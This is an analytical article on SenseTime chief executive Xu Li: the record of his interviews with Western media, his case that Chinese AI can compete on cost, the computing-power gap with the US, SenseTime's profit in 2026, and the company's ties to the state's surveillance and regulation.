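# Xu Li's Interviews with Western Media on China's AI Competitiveness

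## Xu Li, SenseTime and the record of his foreign interviews

Xu Li (徐立) is a Chinese computer scientist and the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of the artificial intelligence company SenseTime. His field is computer vision, the branch of AI that enables computers to interpret images. According to SenseTime's *Corporate Governance* page, he earned two degrees at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2010, was a postdoctoral researcher there until 2013, and then worked for the computer maker Lenovo until March 2015. In *Banned, But Not Broken*, a profile of SenseTime for the magazine The Wire China, Hawkins (2020) credited him with more than fifty published papers. Fortune ranked him in the top ten of its worldwide 40 Under 40 list in 2018.

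Xu Li's statements to foreign audiences are of interest because SenseTime sells Chinese AI abroad while the US government restricts dealings with the company, but they are hard to document. He speaks often in China, for example at the World AI Conference, a government-backed annual event in Shanghai. Only two of his interviews with foreign media have a traceable text, both with the American financial news company Bloomberg, in September 2019 and December 2021. No text has been found of a CNBC interview or of a session at Summer Davos, the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Tianjin or Dalian. Both Bloomberg interviews took place before the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so they don't include his views on it.

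### SenseTime

SenseTime grew out of the Multimedia Laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which Tang Xiao'ou, a computer scientist with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set up in 2001. Hawkins recounts that in 2014 the laboratory presented DeepID, a facial-recognition program that won an international competition with an accuracy of 98.5 percent, higher than human accuracy. Tang founded SenseTime the same year with $10 million from the venture capital firm IDG.

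Accounts of Xu Li's role in the founding differ slightly. Hawkins writes that Tang founded the company with Xu. According to Fortune's *Xu Li*, a short profile from 2018, a group of academics founded it and then brought him in to turn the idea into a business. The company's own biography calls Xu a co-founder, but its dates fit Fortune's version somewhat better, since he was still at Lenovo in early 2015 and joined SenseTime's board only that December. Tang remained a major shareholder until he died in December 2023. Chan and Cheng (2023), in a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, reported his death and the steepest fall in the company's shares in more than a year.

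Facial recognition programs improve as they learn from more faces, and SenseTime's supply grew fast. Slides that Tang showed at MIT in February 2018 listed 300,000 faces under study in 2015 and 200 million in 2017. The company sold software for shop cameras that sort customers by age and gender, and for phone apps that beautify users' faces. By 2018, according to Fortune, it had more than 700 corporate clients, and the Chinese government was also a big customer. The Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba led a $600 million funding round in 2018, and the Japanese group SoftBank and a Chinese fund invested a further $1 billion that September. Several other backers were American, including the chip company Qualcomm and the fund manager Fidelity.

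Xu Li has described SenseTime's purpose in national terms, at least to a Chinese audience. The company's Chinese name, Shang Tang, recalls the Shang dynasty and its first king, and Xu told a Chinese media site that it expressed a hope to "echo past glories" and put Chinese technology at the forefront. Hawkins observed that with foreign partners, the company kept its distance from politics and talked about its academic credentials. This difference is a reason to consider the audience when interpreting anything Xu has said.

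In October 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security placed SenseTime on an export blacklist (*Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List*, 2019), which requires suppliers to get a licence before shipping it anything covered by US export rules. In December 2021 the US Treasury placed it on an investment blacklist (*Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*), which bars Americans from trading its shares.

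SenseTime's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 30 December 2021. In its announcement that day, the company called itself "a Hong Kong born AI software company raised in the Mainland" (SenseTime, 2021). Its business has changed a great deal since. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, it launched SenseNova, a family of large models that included a language model and tools for generative AI, which produces text, images, video or code rather than only recognising or classifying data (SenseTime, 2023).

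Developers need a great deal of computing power to train and run models of this kind. SenseTime had been building its own AI infrastructure, the data centres, chips and software on which companies build models, for five years under the name SenseCore. According to Pandaily's *SenseTime Launches “SenseNova” Foundation Model Sets and AI Computing Systems*, SenseCore then had 27,000 graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, and a total capacity of 5,000 petaflops, or five million trillion calculations a second. SenseTime (2026) reported that generative AI brought in 2.33 billion yuan of the group's 2.91 billion yuan in revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of what the company sells now was therefore not yet on sale when Xu Li spoke to Bloomberg in 2019 and 2021.

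### Singapore, September 2019

Xu's earlier Bloomberg appearance was at "Sooner Than You Think", a conference that Bloomberg held in Singapore. The resulting article, *CEO of Leading AI Startup SenseTime Says Valuation Has Passed $7.5 Billion*, has a 2019 copyright line but no day or month. It includes Xu's remarks about police customers, which Hawkins dates to a month before the export blacklist. The blacklist took effect on 9 October, so the appearance was probably in September.

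SenseTime was still a private company and wanted money and customers. Xu Li told the conference that it was in no hurry to go public and was holding regular roadshows around the world to explain itself to investors, who were funding its move into areas such as chips. He told Bloomberg News that SenseTime would triple its staff in Singapore to about 300 within three years. Temasek, the Singaporean state investment firm, already backed the company, and SenseTime was working with a local university and the education ministry.

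Singapore suited Xu's message because a Chinese company could hire and sell there, outside both China and the United States. The two countries were in a trade dispute, and their technology sectors had begun to separate in trade, investment, research and standards, a process known as decoupling. Bloomberg's reporters already described SenseTime as a possible target for Washington, so much of Xu's job that day was to reassure people, and his remarks on the company's dealings with the Chinese government were part of that effort.

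The record is a news report of a few hundred words. It names two reporters, Lulu Yilun Chen in Hong Kong and Joyce Koh in Singapore, but not the person who questioned Xu Li on stage. He made some of his remarks to the conference and others, such as the staffing plan, to Bloomberg's journalists separately. The report quotes only one full sentence of his, about a leading company's duty to help governments write regulations, and paraphrases the rest. The paraphrasing hardly matters for the Singapore headcount. It matters more for his claim that SenseTime did no direct business with the government, because the meaning of that claim could depend heavily on his exact words.

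The article also shows small signs of haste. Its headline uses the chief executive's valuation of SenseTime, $7.5 billion, but the article also gives a figure of $4.5 billion from the research firm CB Insights. The lower figure is probably old, since Fortune had printed the same number in 2018. One sentence also calls Xu "Li", as though that were his surname, but Chinese names put the family name first and Li is his given name.

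### The interview of December 2021

Two years later SenseTime was selling shares to the public, and the timing of the second interview is complicated. The company's prospectus was dated 7 December 2021, and the US Treasury added SenseTime to its investment blacklist on 10 December. Lau (2021) reported in *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment* that the company had put off the sale by 13 December. A SenseTime notice to the stock exchange, *Expected Publication of a Supplemental Prospectus and Postponement of the Listing*, covered refunds for people who had already applied for shares. Trading began on 30 December.

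Bloomberg interviewed Xu Li in early December, before the US Treasury put SenseTime on its investment blacklist, and released the interview on 30 December, the day of the company's stock market debut. The caption to the video, *SenseTime CEO on IPO, Regulations* (2021), mentions the delay, but a viewer who missed the caption could easily misunderstand the interview. When Xu Li rejects the US blacklist, he means the 2019 export list. He was also making his case to a pool of investors that still included Americans, who could no longer legally buy the shares by the time the interview was released.

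The interview lasts about five minutes. The unnamed interviewer asked about research spending, China's new data-security laws, SenseTime's widening losses, the Chinese government's recent wave of regulation, and American sanctions. These are questions a prospective investor would ask, and Xu Li answered with investors in mind, saying a good deal about how the company would spend the proceeds of its share sale and when it might make a profit.

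The interview text is a machine transcript on CEOInterviews.ai, a website that collects interviews with executives, and it has gaps. It starts ten seconds in, halfway through a sentence. The missing half is on the site's profile page for Xu Li, also under the heading *SenseTime CEO on IPO, Regulations*, where the sentence begins "We would like to invest the proceeds from this Hong Kong IPO". The profile also quotes him as saying that SenseTime "chose a more fundamental but more difficult path". Those words are missing from the transcript, where his answer on research spending starts partway through. In another answer he calls for "two parts" of regulation, but the transcript doesn't include them. They are presumably the "agility" and "immediacy" mentioned in the profile's summary. Several of the interviewer's questions also break off. These gaps suggest that the transcription dropped passages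 that are in the video.

The site also holds a second copy of *SenseTime CEO on IPO, Regulations* (2021), which attributes the answers to Bing Xu, another founder of the company. The two copies match until the five-minute mark, apart from small differences in wording and punctuation. At that point, the copy under Xu Li's name ends with the interviewer saying "I see. Thank you.", while in the other the interviewer asks about sourcing from overseas and gets an answer about foreign components and domestic suppliers.

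The two versions cannot both be right. The interviewer had raised overseas sourcing in the previous question, so a follow-up would have been natural, but a transcription program could also have invented a plausible ending from that question. Neither of the site's two summaries mentions the extra answer, which is weak evidence that it is not genuine. Without Bloomberg's recording to check, it is safer not to attribute the answer to Xu Li.

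The speaker's identity is more certain than his exact words. Bloomberg's caption gives Xu Li's name and title, and even the summary above the copy filed under Bing Xu calls the speaker "CEO Xu Li". The two copies agree, but both come from the same site and presumably from the same audio, so their agreement is enough to trust the gist of an answer but not to support an argument that depends on a single phrase. For instance, one line has him saying that "the owner of data is the data processor", which may be a mistake by him, an interpreter or the software. Neither Bloomberg record establishes what language he was speaking, so the English quotations may be his own English or someone's translation of his Chinese.

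### Xu Li and Xu Bing

The mix-up on CEOInterviews.ai is an extreme case of a common confusion between Xu Li and Xu Bing. They share a surname and a company, but these sources don't show that they are related. English-language outlets sometimes put their surnames last, as Li Xu and Bing Xu, and headlines usually shorten both names to "Xu". A headline about "SenseTime's Xu" is often about Xu Bing.

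Xu Bing was a student in Tang's circle who became the company's fundraiser. According to zhangxinyue (2025), in *SenseTime Co-Founder Xu Bing to Step Down from Board*, a report for the Chinese business site TMTPost, he played a key part in raising more than $1 billion in 2017 and 2018. He left the board in June 2025 to concentrate on the group's chip business. He now has his own platform as chairman of Sunrise, a chip company that SenseTime spun off at the end of 2024. In remarks that zhangxinyue (2025) reported in July 2025, Xu Bing complained of the "computing power tax" China pays.

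Xu Li is most easily confused with Xu Bing on the subject where readers would most want Xu Li's opinion, China's ability to compete in AI. In May 2024 Bloomberg ran an interview under the headline *China Chipmakers Are Catching Up Fast in AI, SenseTime’s Xu Says* (2024). This was Xu Bing, speaking at a UBS investment conference in Hong Kong. He estimated that the American leaders had about ten times the computing resources available in Asia, and he predicted that the gap would not last, because "compute is a commodity". Xu Li, SenseTime's chief executive, may well agree, but the interview is evidence only of Xu Bing's views. Hawkins's profile quotes both men. The "Xu" who discusses the company's name and its police customers is Xu Li, while Xu Bing gave the assurance that SenseTime had enough hardware in reserve to cope with the export blacklist.

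Xu Li's title of chief executive usually identifies him, but a website's assurance is not enough. CEOInterviews.ai says that both software and people have checked who is speaking in each transcript, yet its *Bing Xu* page, headed "Cofounder, SenseTime", lists Xu Li's interview next to a video about writing faster code for Nvidia chips. The Bing Xu in that video appears to be neither Xu Li nor SenseTime's cofounder. He works for a company called INT21 and helped write the original paper on generative adversarial networks, an early technique for producing images with AI.

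## Xu Li's case that Chinese AI can compete, before and after ChatGPT

Xu Li's argument about competition is mostly about costs, and he had worked it out well before ChatGPT. He first applied it to SenseTime and its rivals. By 2026 he was presenting low cost as the strength of Chinese AI in general.

### Cheap models and early spending

Xu Li told Bloomberg in December 2021, in *SenseTime CEO on IPO, Regulations*, that "the production cost for technology is the key factor in commercializing it". He said the industry had entered a second phase, in which companies had to bring that cost down until AI suited all kinds of everyday uses. He raised the problem again in 2022, in the South China Morning Post's *SenseTime defied US sanction to raise capital in Hong Kong*. (Alibaba, a SenseTime investor, owns the newspaper.) He said most people agreed that AI was good for industry, "but the cost is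 too high", and that a boss who hears that an AI system will break even in 50 years "will prefer to use manpower".

AI was expensive partly because computer vision companies usually trained a separate model for each task. The Changning district of Shanghai, for instance, used 1,000 cameras and a set of algorithms to detect illegal parking, flooding and other problems on its roads. A model that recognises parked cars cannot detect floods. The cost of developing facial recognition is easy to recover because many customers want it, but few want a flood detector for one district's roads.

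Xu Li's answer was to mass-produce models. He told Bloomberg that 60 percent of the money from the share sale would go into research and development, to build an "artificial intelligence algorithm center" for this purpose. SenseTime had already made more than 34,000 commercial models on SenseCore by the end of 2021, according to the South China Morning Post. The "more difficult path" he spoke of in the same interview was "investing in AI infrastructure at an early stage", according to the quotation page *We chose a more fundamental but more difficult path*. He said the investment was already producing effects of scale.

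The argument is that a company pays for its data centre and training software once and spreads that cost over thousands of models. Each new model then costs less, so more tasks become worth automating, and the company can serve industries where a smaller rival would lose money. A rival that starts later has to spend a similar sum before it can match the price.

He had already explained that last step to a Chinese audience in 2018, in an interview with the technology publication 36Kr. In the English translation, KrASIA's *$600 million on two things*, he compared SenseTime's spending to putting money in the bank, because the company was setting up barriers now to collect better interest later. He said SenseTime could have trained its algorithms with Google's TensorFlow, but it built its own training platform to avoid depending on someone else's system. The platform took more than 8,000 graphics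 processors and hundreds of millions of yuan a year, but it let SenseTime finish in half an hour what took others days or weeks. He expected capital to flow to a few companies, with high profits for the first, much lower ones for the second and hardly any for the third.

Xu Li also told 36Kr that Chinese companies were not used to paying much for software, a difficulty that doesn't come up in either Bloomberg record. A client might bargain a 60 million yuan package down to 50 million, he said, then demand a bigger discount the next year because the supplier seemed to have done little. This weakens an important part of his case. Cheaper production helps AI spread, but if customers can bargain away the savings, the company that paid for the infrastructure may not get its money back.

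His claims in Singapore in 2019 fit the same plan. Caixin Global's *AI Upstart SenseTime’s Valuation Passes $7.5 Billion, CEO Says* (2019), a reprint of the Bloomberg report dated 6 September, reports that he said revenue was growing at triple-digit percentages. SenseTime was still spending more cash than it took in because it was investing in new areas such as chips. It had spent two years on a chip for training AI models, which he said "may complement" those of Nvidia, the American market leader. This was a modest claim, since he presented the chip as an addition to Nvidia's rather than a replacement. SenseTime has since spun off its chip business.

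SenseTime's triple-digit growth did not last. Its revenue was 3.45 billion yuan in 2020 and began to fall sharply in 2022. Doubling its revenue for the first half of 2026 gives about 5.8 billion yuan for the year, which is roughly 70 percent more than in 2020 but less than a single year of triple-digit growth would have produced.

Xu Li also told the newspaper in 2022 that the infrastructure needed two years of investment, after which costs would be smaller and "the company can see handsome profits coming". Investors were less patient, and SenseTime's shares had fallen 47 percent on 30 June, the day early shareholders became free to sell. The share sale had raised HK$6.64 billion, and 60 percent of that would have paid for less than a year and a half of research at the 2020 rate. The plan therefore depended on revenue growing quickly or on more money from investors.

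### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. One such model can do many jobs that once needed separate models. This made SenseTime's 34,000 models less of an advantage but made large data centres more valuable. Xu Li could keep his argument about infrastructure, but he now needed to make a large model cheap to run as well as to produce.

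SenseTime presented its response on 10 April 2023 at its data centre in the Lingang district of Shanghai, where Xu Li demonstrated SenseChat, a chatbot based on the SenseNova models. *China's SenseTime unveils new AI products and chatbot*, a Reuters report by Ye, described the chatbot writing an email, telling a story about a cat catching a fish, and writing computer code. Wang Xiaogang, another co-founder, said that SenseChat had more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and that the company had been developing large models for five years.

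The company also showed an image generator, a tool for making digital avatars and two for 3D modelling. Clients were meant to combine them to make sales videos in which AI generated the presenter, the setting and the products. Xu Li said such a broadcast could run day and night, and viewers might not be able to tell whether the night-time presenter was a real person.

His forecast about programming attracted the most attention abroad. He said that people did about 80 percent of the work in AI development, and that in future AI would do 80 percent while people directed and polished the rest. Business Today's *SenseTime Shows Off New AI-Powered SenseChat, ChatGPT Rival* (2023) and China Economic Review's *SenseTime releases ChatGPT challenger* both report the forecast in almost identical passages, which apparently come from the same Bloomberg report. Neither gives a date for the change.

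*Chinese AI firm SenseTime launches ChatGPT rival SenseNova* (Cao and Ren) reported that Xu also expected Chinese chatbots to develop quickly among businesses before companies offered them to consumers. This view suited SenseTime, which mostly sold to companies and named online shops and game developers as likely clients. Xu said "initially", so the later growth of consumer chatbots doesn't prove him wrong, though it does show that businesses kept no lasting lead. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reported that Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 345 million monthly users by September 2026.

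The press had doubts about the launch. SenseTime gave no detailed plan for releasing the products, though people at the event could try them. Business Today asked whether Chinese companies could keep getting the advanced chips that large models need, since Washington had restricted chip sales the year before. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, warned that Chinese companies might not make money from the technology for a while.

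No text of a CNBC interview with Xu Li about ChatGPT is traceable.

The best record of how Xu's argument developed after ChatGPT is what he told a Chinese audience at the World AI Conference in July 2026. 央视财经's *中国企业投身AI普惠徐立谈让所有人都能用上AI* (2026), a post by the finance channel of Chinese state television, quotes his remarks. He did not want AI to be a privilege for the few, and said the key to China's AI development was to make AI usable by everyone, which meant bringing its cost down to an excellent level. He said disruptive technologies tend to become infrastructure and get much cheaper, and that Chinese AI companies had gone especially far in that direction.

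Xu described low cost differently to investors. In August 2026, when SenseTime announced its half-year results, he said the company's strategy would lower the cost of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that developers use to measure a model's output, and also let SenseTime "move beyond pure price competition". Both can be true, because a company can cut its costs without passing on all the savings. But very low prices help China spread AI widely, while SenseTime needs prices high enough to earn back what it spent, the same difficulty Xu described to 36Kr in 2018.

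SenseTime now sells the services of its AI infrastructure, SenseCore, which it calls a "Token Factory", to four other developers of large models. SenseTime's news page cites a market study that gives SenseCore nearly 50 percent of China's market for "neoclouds", specialist companies that rent out AI computing. Xu Li promised one large investment that would serve many customers, and SenseCore's services are closer to that than anything SenseTime sold in 2021.

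### Does computing power decide the race?

Sceptics think that access to chips matters much more than cheap production. Training a large model takes computing power, and so does every answer it gives. If American companies have many times as much computing power, they can train bigger models, run more experiments and serve more customers, however carefully a Chinese company manages its costs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes this case and predicts that China's shortage will get worse because demand for computing is growing exponentially. It describes catching up with Nvidia as virtually impossible for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer.

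SenseTime's own management accepted part of this. In May 2024, Xu Bing estimated that the United States had a tenfold lead in computing resources. He also told Bloomberg that estimates of China's overall lag ranged from one to three years, but he expected Chinese chips to improve quickly and thought Asia had enough talent and data to catch up.

More recent estimates of the hardware gap are no smaller, although they measure different things. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied each company's chip performance by the number of chips it makes and concluded that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations went further, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated. If Huawei starts at one twenty-fifth,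 a hundredfold increase would take it to four times Nvidia's present output, so Nvidia's output would have to grow more than eightfold for the claim to hold.

The most detailed evidence concerns a single Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye (2026) studied for the research group Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite photographs to work out how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, and from that estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. The three buildings in operation probably hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, which together match about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used for comparison.

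That is around 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which belongs to the American company SpaceX. The estimate is uncertain. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at between 36,000 and 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 if the figure for the American site is exact. The comparison is also between two sites rather than two countries, but they found only two Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

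China is shorter of chips than of data centres. Everlyn and colleagues put total data-centre capacity, including non-AI uses, at 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026 and over 24 in China. Chinese companies can also get computing power from sources other than Huawei. A research director at Gavekal Research told Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, that many advanced chips still reached China through the grey market and that Chinese companies could rent computing abroad. The 25-fold gap between Huawei and Nvidia therefore overstates the gap between the computing power available to Chinese and American developers.

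By most measures, Chinese models are months behind American ones, a smaller gap than we would expect if computing power alone decided the race. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026).

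Three months later, the gap looked smaller. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models at one kind of programming in tests by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40 percent less. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, a figure that can't be converted into months.

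It is not settled whether Chinese models are catching up or falling behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months because of export controls, Chinese chip technology that was still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the output of another).

On this evidence, computing power limits Chinese developers but doesn't alone determine whether they can compete. Xu Li's argument is strongest on the question he asked, which was how AI spreads. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told Zheng that China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were cheaper to run and good enough for most tasks. He also thought that Chinese companies might be adopting AI faster than American ones. Sceptics can fairly reply that a popular model needs many chips to answer its users,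 and Zheng reports that shortages limit how fast Chinese companies can meet growing demand.

This success also belongs mostly to other companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which developed the Chinese models in these comparisons. SenseTime says its models matched or beat leading foreign ones on several benchmarks, but that is its own account. Low-cost Chinese AI can do well without SenseTime profiting from it.

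### The profit of 2026

Xu Li told Bloomberg in December 2021 that SenseTime saw "a very clear path to achieving profitability in the next few years". In May 2024, Xu Bing aimed for a profit within two years. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence called that too optimistic, telling Bloomberg that SenseTime was too small, lacked a clear competitive edge and had used up 4.7 billion yuan in cash in 2023.

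In August 2026, the company announced a profit for the first half of the year, its first since listing. Whether it kept the promise depends on the definition of profit. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives several measures, and TMTPost's *商汤的6亿利润，从哪来？*, a Chinese analysis of where the profit came from, also covers cash flow.

| Measure, first half of 2026 | Million yuan | What it covers |
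|---|---|---|
| Net profit under international accounting standards | 617.3 | All gains and losses, including changes in the value of investments |
| Adjusted net loss | −385.9 | Leaves out unrealised investment gains, share-based pay and some other items |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 384.9 | Also leaves out interest, tax and the falling value of equipment and other assets |
| Cash flow from operations | −764 | Cash that the business took in, minus cash that it paid out |

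The official profit came from investments. SenseTime recorded 2.127 billion yuan of "other gains", including about 1.249 billion in unrealised gains on financial assets and 521 million from disposing of subsidiaries. The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026) attributed the result to a rally in AI-related assets that helped cover operating losses. Even the adjusted loss may understate how much the main business lost, because TMTPost notes that it doesn't exclude all of the other gains. Judging by the published figures, close to 900 million yuan of them appear to remain in it.

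SenseTime's business has improved. Its adjusted loss was 67 percent smaller than a year earlier, and gross profit rose from 38.5 to 41.4 percent of revenue. The company says that its earlier spending on technology and infrastructure is "beginning to yield economies of scale", which is what Xu Li predicted. But some of the improvement came from employing fewer people. SenseTime cut research spending by 17 percent, mainly through lower staff costs, and its workforce shrank from 6,113 at the end of 2021 to 2,472 at the end of 2025.

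Xu Li's prediction that investment would shrink after two years has not come true. SenseTime added 2.695 billion yuan of property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and the depreciation and running costs of its AI data centres rose to about 529 million yuan, from 167 million a year earlier. Large models have led to a new round of spending, which SenseTime is funding partly with new money from shareholders. TMTPost points out that the company doesn't publish a separate profit margin for generative AI, so outsiders can't tell whether that business covers the cost of its own computers. If customers keep the new servers busy, the cost of each job will fall as he said it would, but idle servers will add to the losses.

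## Cooperation, regulation and SenseTime's ties to the Chinese state

In 2019, SenseTime's closeness to the Chinese government was a common reason to distrust the company, and distrust can hurt sales abroad even when prices are low. Xu Li tried to address this at the Singapore conference that September. Bloomberg paraphrased him as saying that SenseTime did no direct business with the government, neither owned nor accessed its customers' data, and worked with the public sector mainly on a code of AI ethics.

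### What "directly" meant

Xu Li also said in Singapore that the police and other official agencies used SenseTime's technology, which they bought through third parties. He was therefore denying direct contracts, not police use of the technology. In such sales, SenseTime licenses its software to a security company, which sells the finished system to the police.

Such sales were common. Schmitz (2018), in *Facial Recognition In China Is Big Business As Local Governments Boost Surveillance*, reported that SenseTime supplied the core technology to seven of China's ten largest security firms. A SenseTime spokesman told Hawkins that some government contracts came from "state-owned companies with a focus on smart-city applications". In those cases the state both owned the middleman and used the product, so the sales were indirect only in a narrow legal sense.

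Xu's own remarks from a year earlier are the main difficulty for his claim. At the World AI Conference in September 2018, he rejected the idea that Chinese AI start-ups depended on government contracts. In South China Morning Post's *China’s latest AI champion says technical standards needed for healthy development*, he put such contracts at about 20 percent of SenseTime's revenue, or "a little over 30 per cent if indirect dealings are included".

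Other reports from the period describe the state as a customer. A Reuters report that Firstpost carried in November 2017 listed the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, among SenseTime's major clients. According to South China Morning Post's *Meet SenseTime, Hong Kong’s first hi-tech unicorn that no one’s heard of*, the company was also working with one of the ministry's research institutes on an online identity system for citizens. SenseTime's chief marketing officer, June Jin, told Schmitz that the company had worked with 40 public security bureaus (local police forces) and that surveillance made up a third of its business. None of these reports describes the contracts, and a "client" might have bought through a middleman. That would not explain Xu's 20 percent, because he counted indirect dealings separately.

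SenseTime may have moved its government sales to intermediaries between the two statements, or Bloomberg's paraphrase may have left out a qualification, such as that he meant only the central government. If neither happened, the claim was wrong.

SenseTime probably did not move entirely to intermediaries. In its December 2021 prospectus, the company wrote that it delivered SenseFoundry, its city-management software, primarily to "customers in public sectors" and charged them licence fees. The number of Chinese cities it served rose from 21 at the end of 2018 to 45 a year later and 115 by June 2021. The Standard's *Testing time for SenseTime IPO* put city projects at more than 47 percent of revenue in the first half of 2021. That category isn't identical to the government contracts Xu counted in 2018, but it suggests that the company came to rely more on public customers.

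SenseTime's defenders can point out that much of this work is mundane. According to the prospectus, one city in eastern China used SenseFoundry to find badly parked bicycles, and parking violations fell by 35 percent during 2020. In a southern city, the share of moped riders and passengers wearing helmets rose from 44 to 94 percent in a month. Police work can also be legitimate. *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You* (Barrett, 2018) reported the company's claim that its technology had helped police in Guangzhou identify more than 2,000 suspects and solve close to 100 cases.

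Critics object that the sales route makes no difference to the person being filmed. SenseFoundry also measures crowd density and tracks people who prowl near restricted areas. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Barrett that Chinese surveillance systems were meant to "weave a tighter net of social control" and make it harder to push for reform. Luciano Floridi, who then directed Oxford University's Digital Ethics Lab, rejected the excuse that a company is "just producing a tool". Xu's wording does not answer this objection because it concerns who signs the contract, not what the buyer does with the product.

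The most serious accusation against SenseTime concerns Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The US government cited abuses there when it put the company on its export blacklist in 2019. SenseTime denies any involvement and says its technology has never been used unethically.

Hawkins describes two joint ventures that complicate the denial. One, Tangli Technology, provided data analysis and surveillance for police in Xinjiang. SenseTime held 49 percent of the other, SenseNets, until 2018. A Dutch security researcher, Victor Gevers, later discovered that SenseNets had left a database open on the internet. It contained location data on more than 2.6 million people in Xinjiang and labeled them by ethnicity. SenseTime left both ventures, and the database doesn't prove that its own software was used there.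 But a statement about direct business doesn't cover any profit SenseTime made from police work as a shareholder.

The state also supported SenseTime as an investor and patron. The state-owned Bank of China and the investment bank CICC were early investors, and in 2018 the Ministry of Science and Technology named the company to its "National Team" of AI developers. A code of ethics looks like a small part of this relationship, though none of this shows that officials control SenseTime. In June 2026 the company signed a memorandum with the public corporation that runs Hong Kong's science parks to build AI data centres in the city, according to Gasgoo's *Construction Launches on Hong Kong's Largest Domestic Intelligent Computing Center* (2026).

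### Customers' data

Xu Li's second assurance, that customers owned their information and SenseTime would never try to access it, is better supported. It is largely consistent with the prospectus, in which SenseTime states that city authorities store and control all data SenseFoundry collects and that the company does not "acquire or process" it.

There is one exception in the arrangement SenseTime described two years later. Customers agree to provide some data to train and improve the software's models, on their own systems and under their own supervision. No copy needs to leave the building, but the software still learns from the footage, so "never" was too strong.

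This arrangement protects the customer more than the people being filmed. SenseTime's lawyers advised that Chinese city authorities may not need people's consent to collect data for public security. If someone complains, the contracts make the customer responsible.

Xu understood why the use of personal data might make people uneasy. In KrASIA's *How to make money from the digitization of the physical world*, a translated interview from 2018, he imagined a company that knows someone's front door is broken and sends them advertisements for doors. The person might well suspect constant surveillance, he said, which made personal data hard to sell. But he also expected security cameras in buildings and airports to be linked one day. Since companies would not willingly hand over their data, he thought the government might take a central role in data sharing, after removing identifying details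 from its own data. SenseTime's critics, however, see the state as the main danger.

### When to regulate, and who writes the rules

Xu Li wanted governments to regulate AI rather than ban it. In May 2019, after San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, he said that governments "should craft regulations, instead of restricting use". According to Dai, in *Cities should regulate facial recognition instead of banning it*, he called new rules "crucial" to wider adoption of the technology and suggested that San Francisco would be an exception.

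Xu discussed the timing of regulation with Bloomberg in December 2021, after a year in which the Chinese government had imposed new rules on online gaming and private tutoring. In *SenseTime CEO on IPO, Regulations*, he says that regulators who act too early misjudge an industry's boundaries because they don't yet understand the technology. Acting late is "a painful process", he says, because investors have by then put a great deal of money into the sector and changing course takes much more effort. He therefore thinks regulators should keep adjusting what they regulate and how.

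Scholars of technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. A technology is easiest to change while it is new, when nobody knows its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change.

Adjusting rules frequently is a reasonable response, but it leaves open who decides when a rule is timely. If regulators must understand the technology first, the companies that build it are in the best position to say that regulators don't. Xu wanted companies to talk to regulators and academics, but did not mention the people the cameras film. He described the risk of delay as misdirected investment, a natural concern for someone selling shares, rather than harm to the public.

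His reasoning can also support San Francisco's ban. If early rules are likely to be mistaken, a temporary ban in a city that has not yet bought cameras may be one of the easier mistakes to undo. A city that has already installed thousands faces the painful correction he described.

In November 2019, SenseTime announced that the Chinese government had appointed it to lead a working group on national standards for facial recognition (Ding, 2019, *Government Asks SenseTime to Lead Plans for National Facial-Recognition Standards*). The group had 27 members, including the internet company Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. SenseTime said weak rules on accuracy and data storage had led to fraud and identity theft. A spokesperson told Sixth Tone that nobody had yet decided whether the standard would be legally binding (*27 Companies Drafting China's First National Facial Recognition Standard*,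 2019).

A year earlier, Xu had told the South China Morning Post how standards could help companies. When he first showed his facial recognition to Chinese immigration officials, one replied that they had known about the technology for 20 years and that it was only 53 percent accurate, even combined with fingerprints. An official accuracy test would have helped him persuade them. Common standards would also spare suppliers from meeting different requirements for each customer. Xu suggested grading suppliers by how far buyers could trust them, with financial security as the highest grade and entertainment as the lowest. A company with very accurate software would do well under such a system, and smaller rivals might struggle to qualify.

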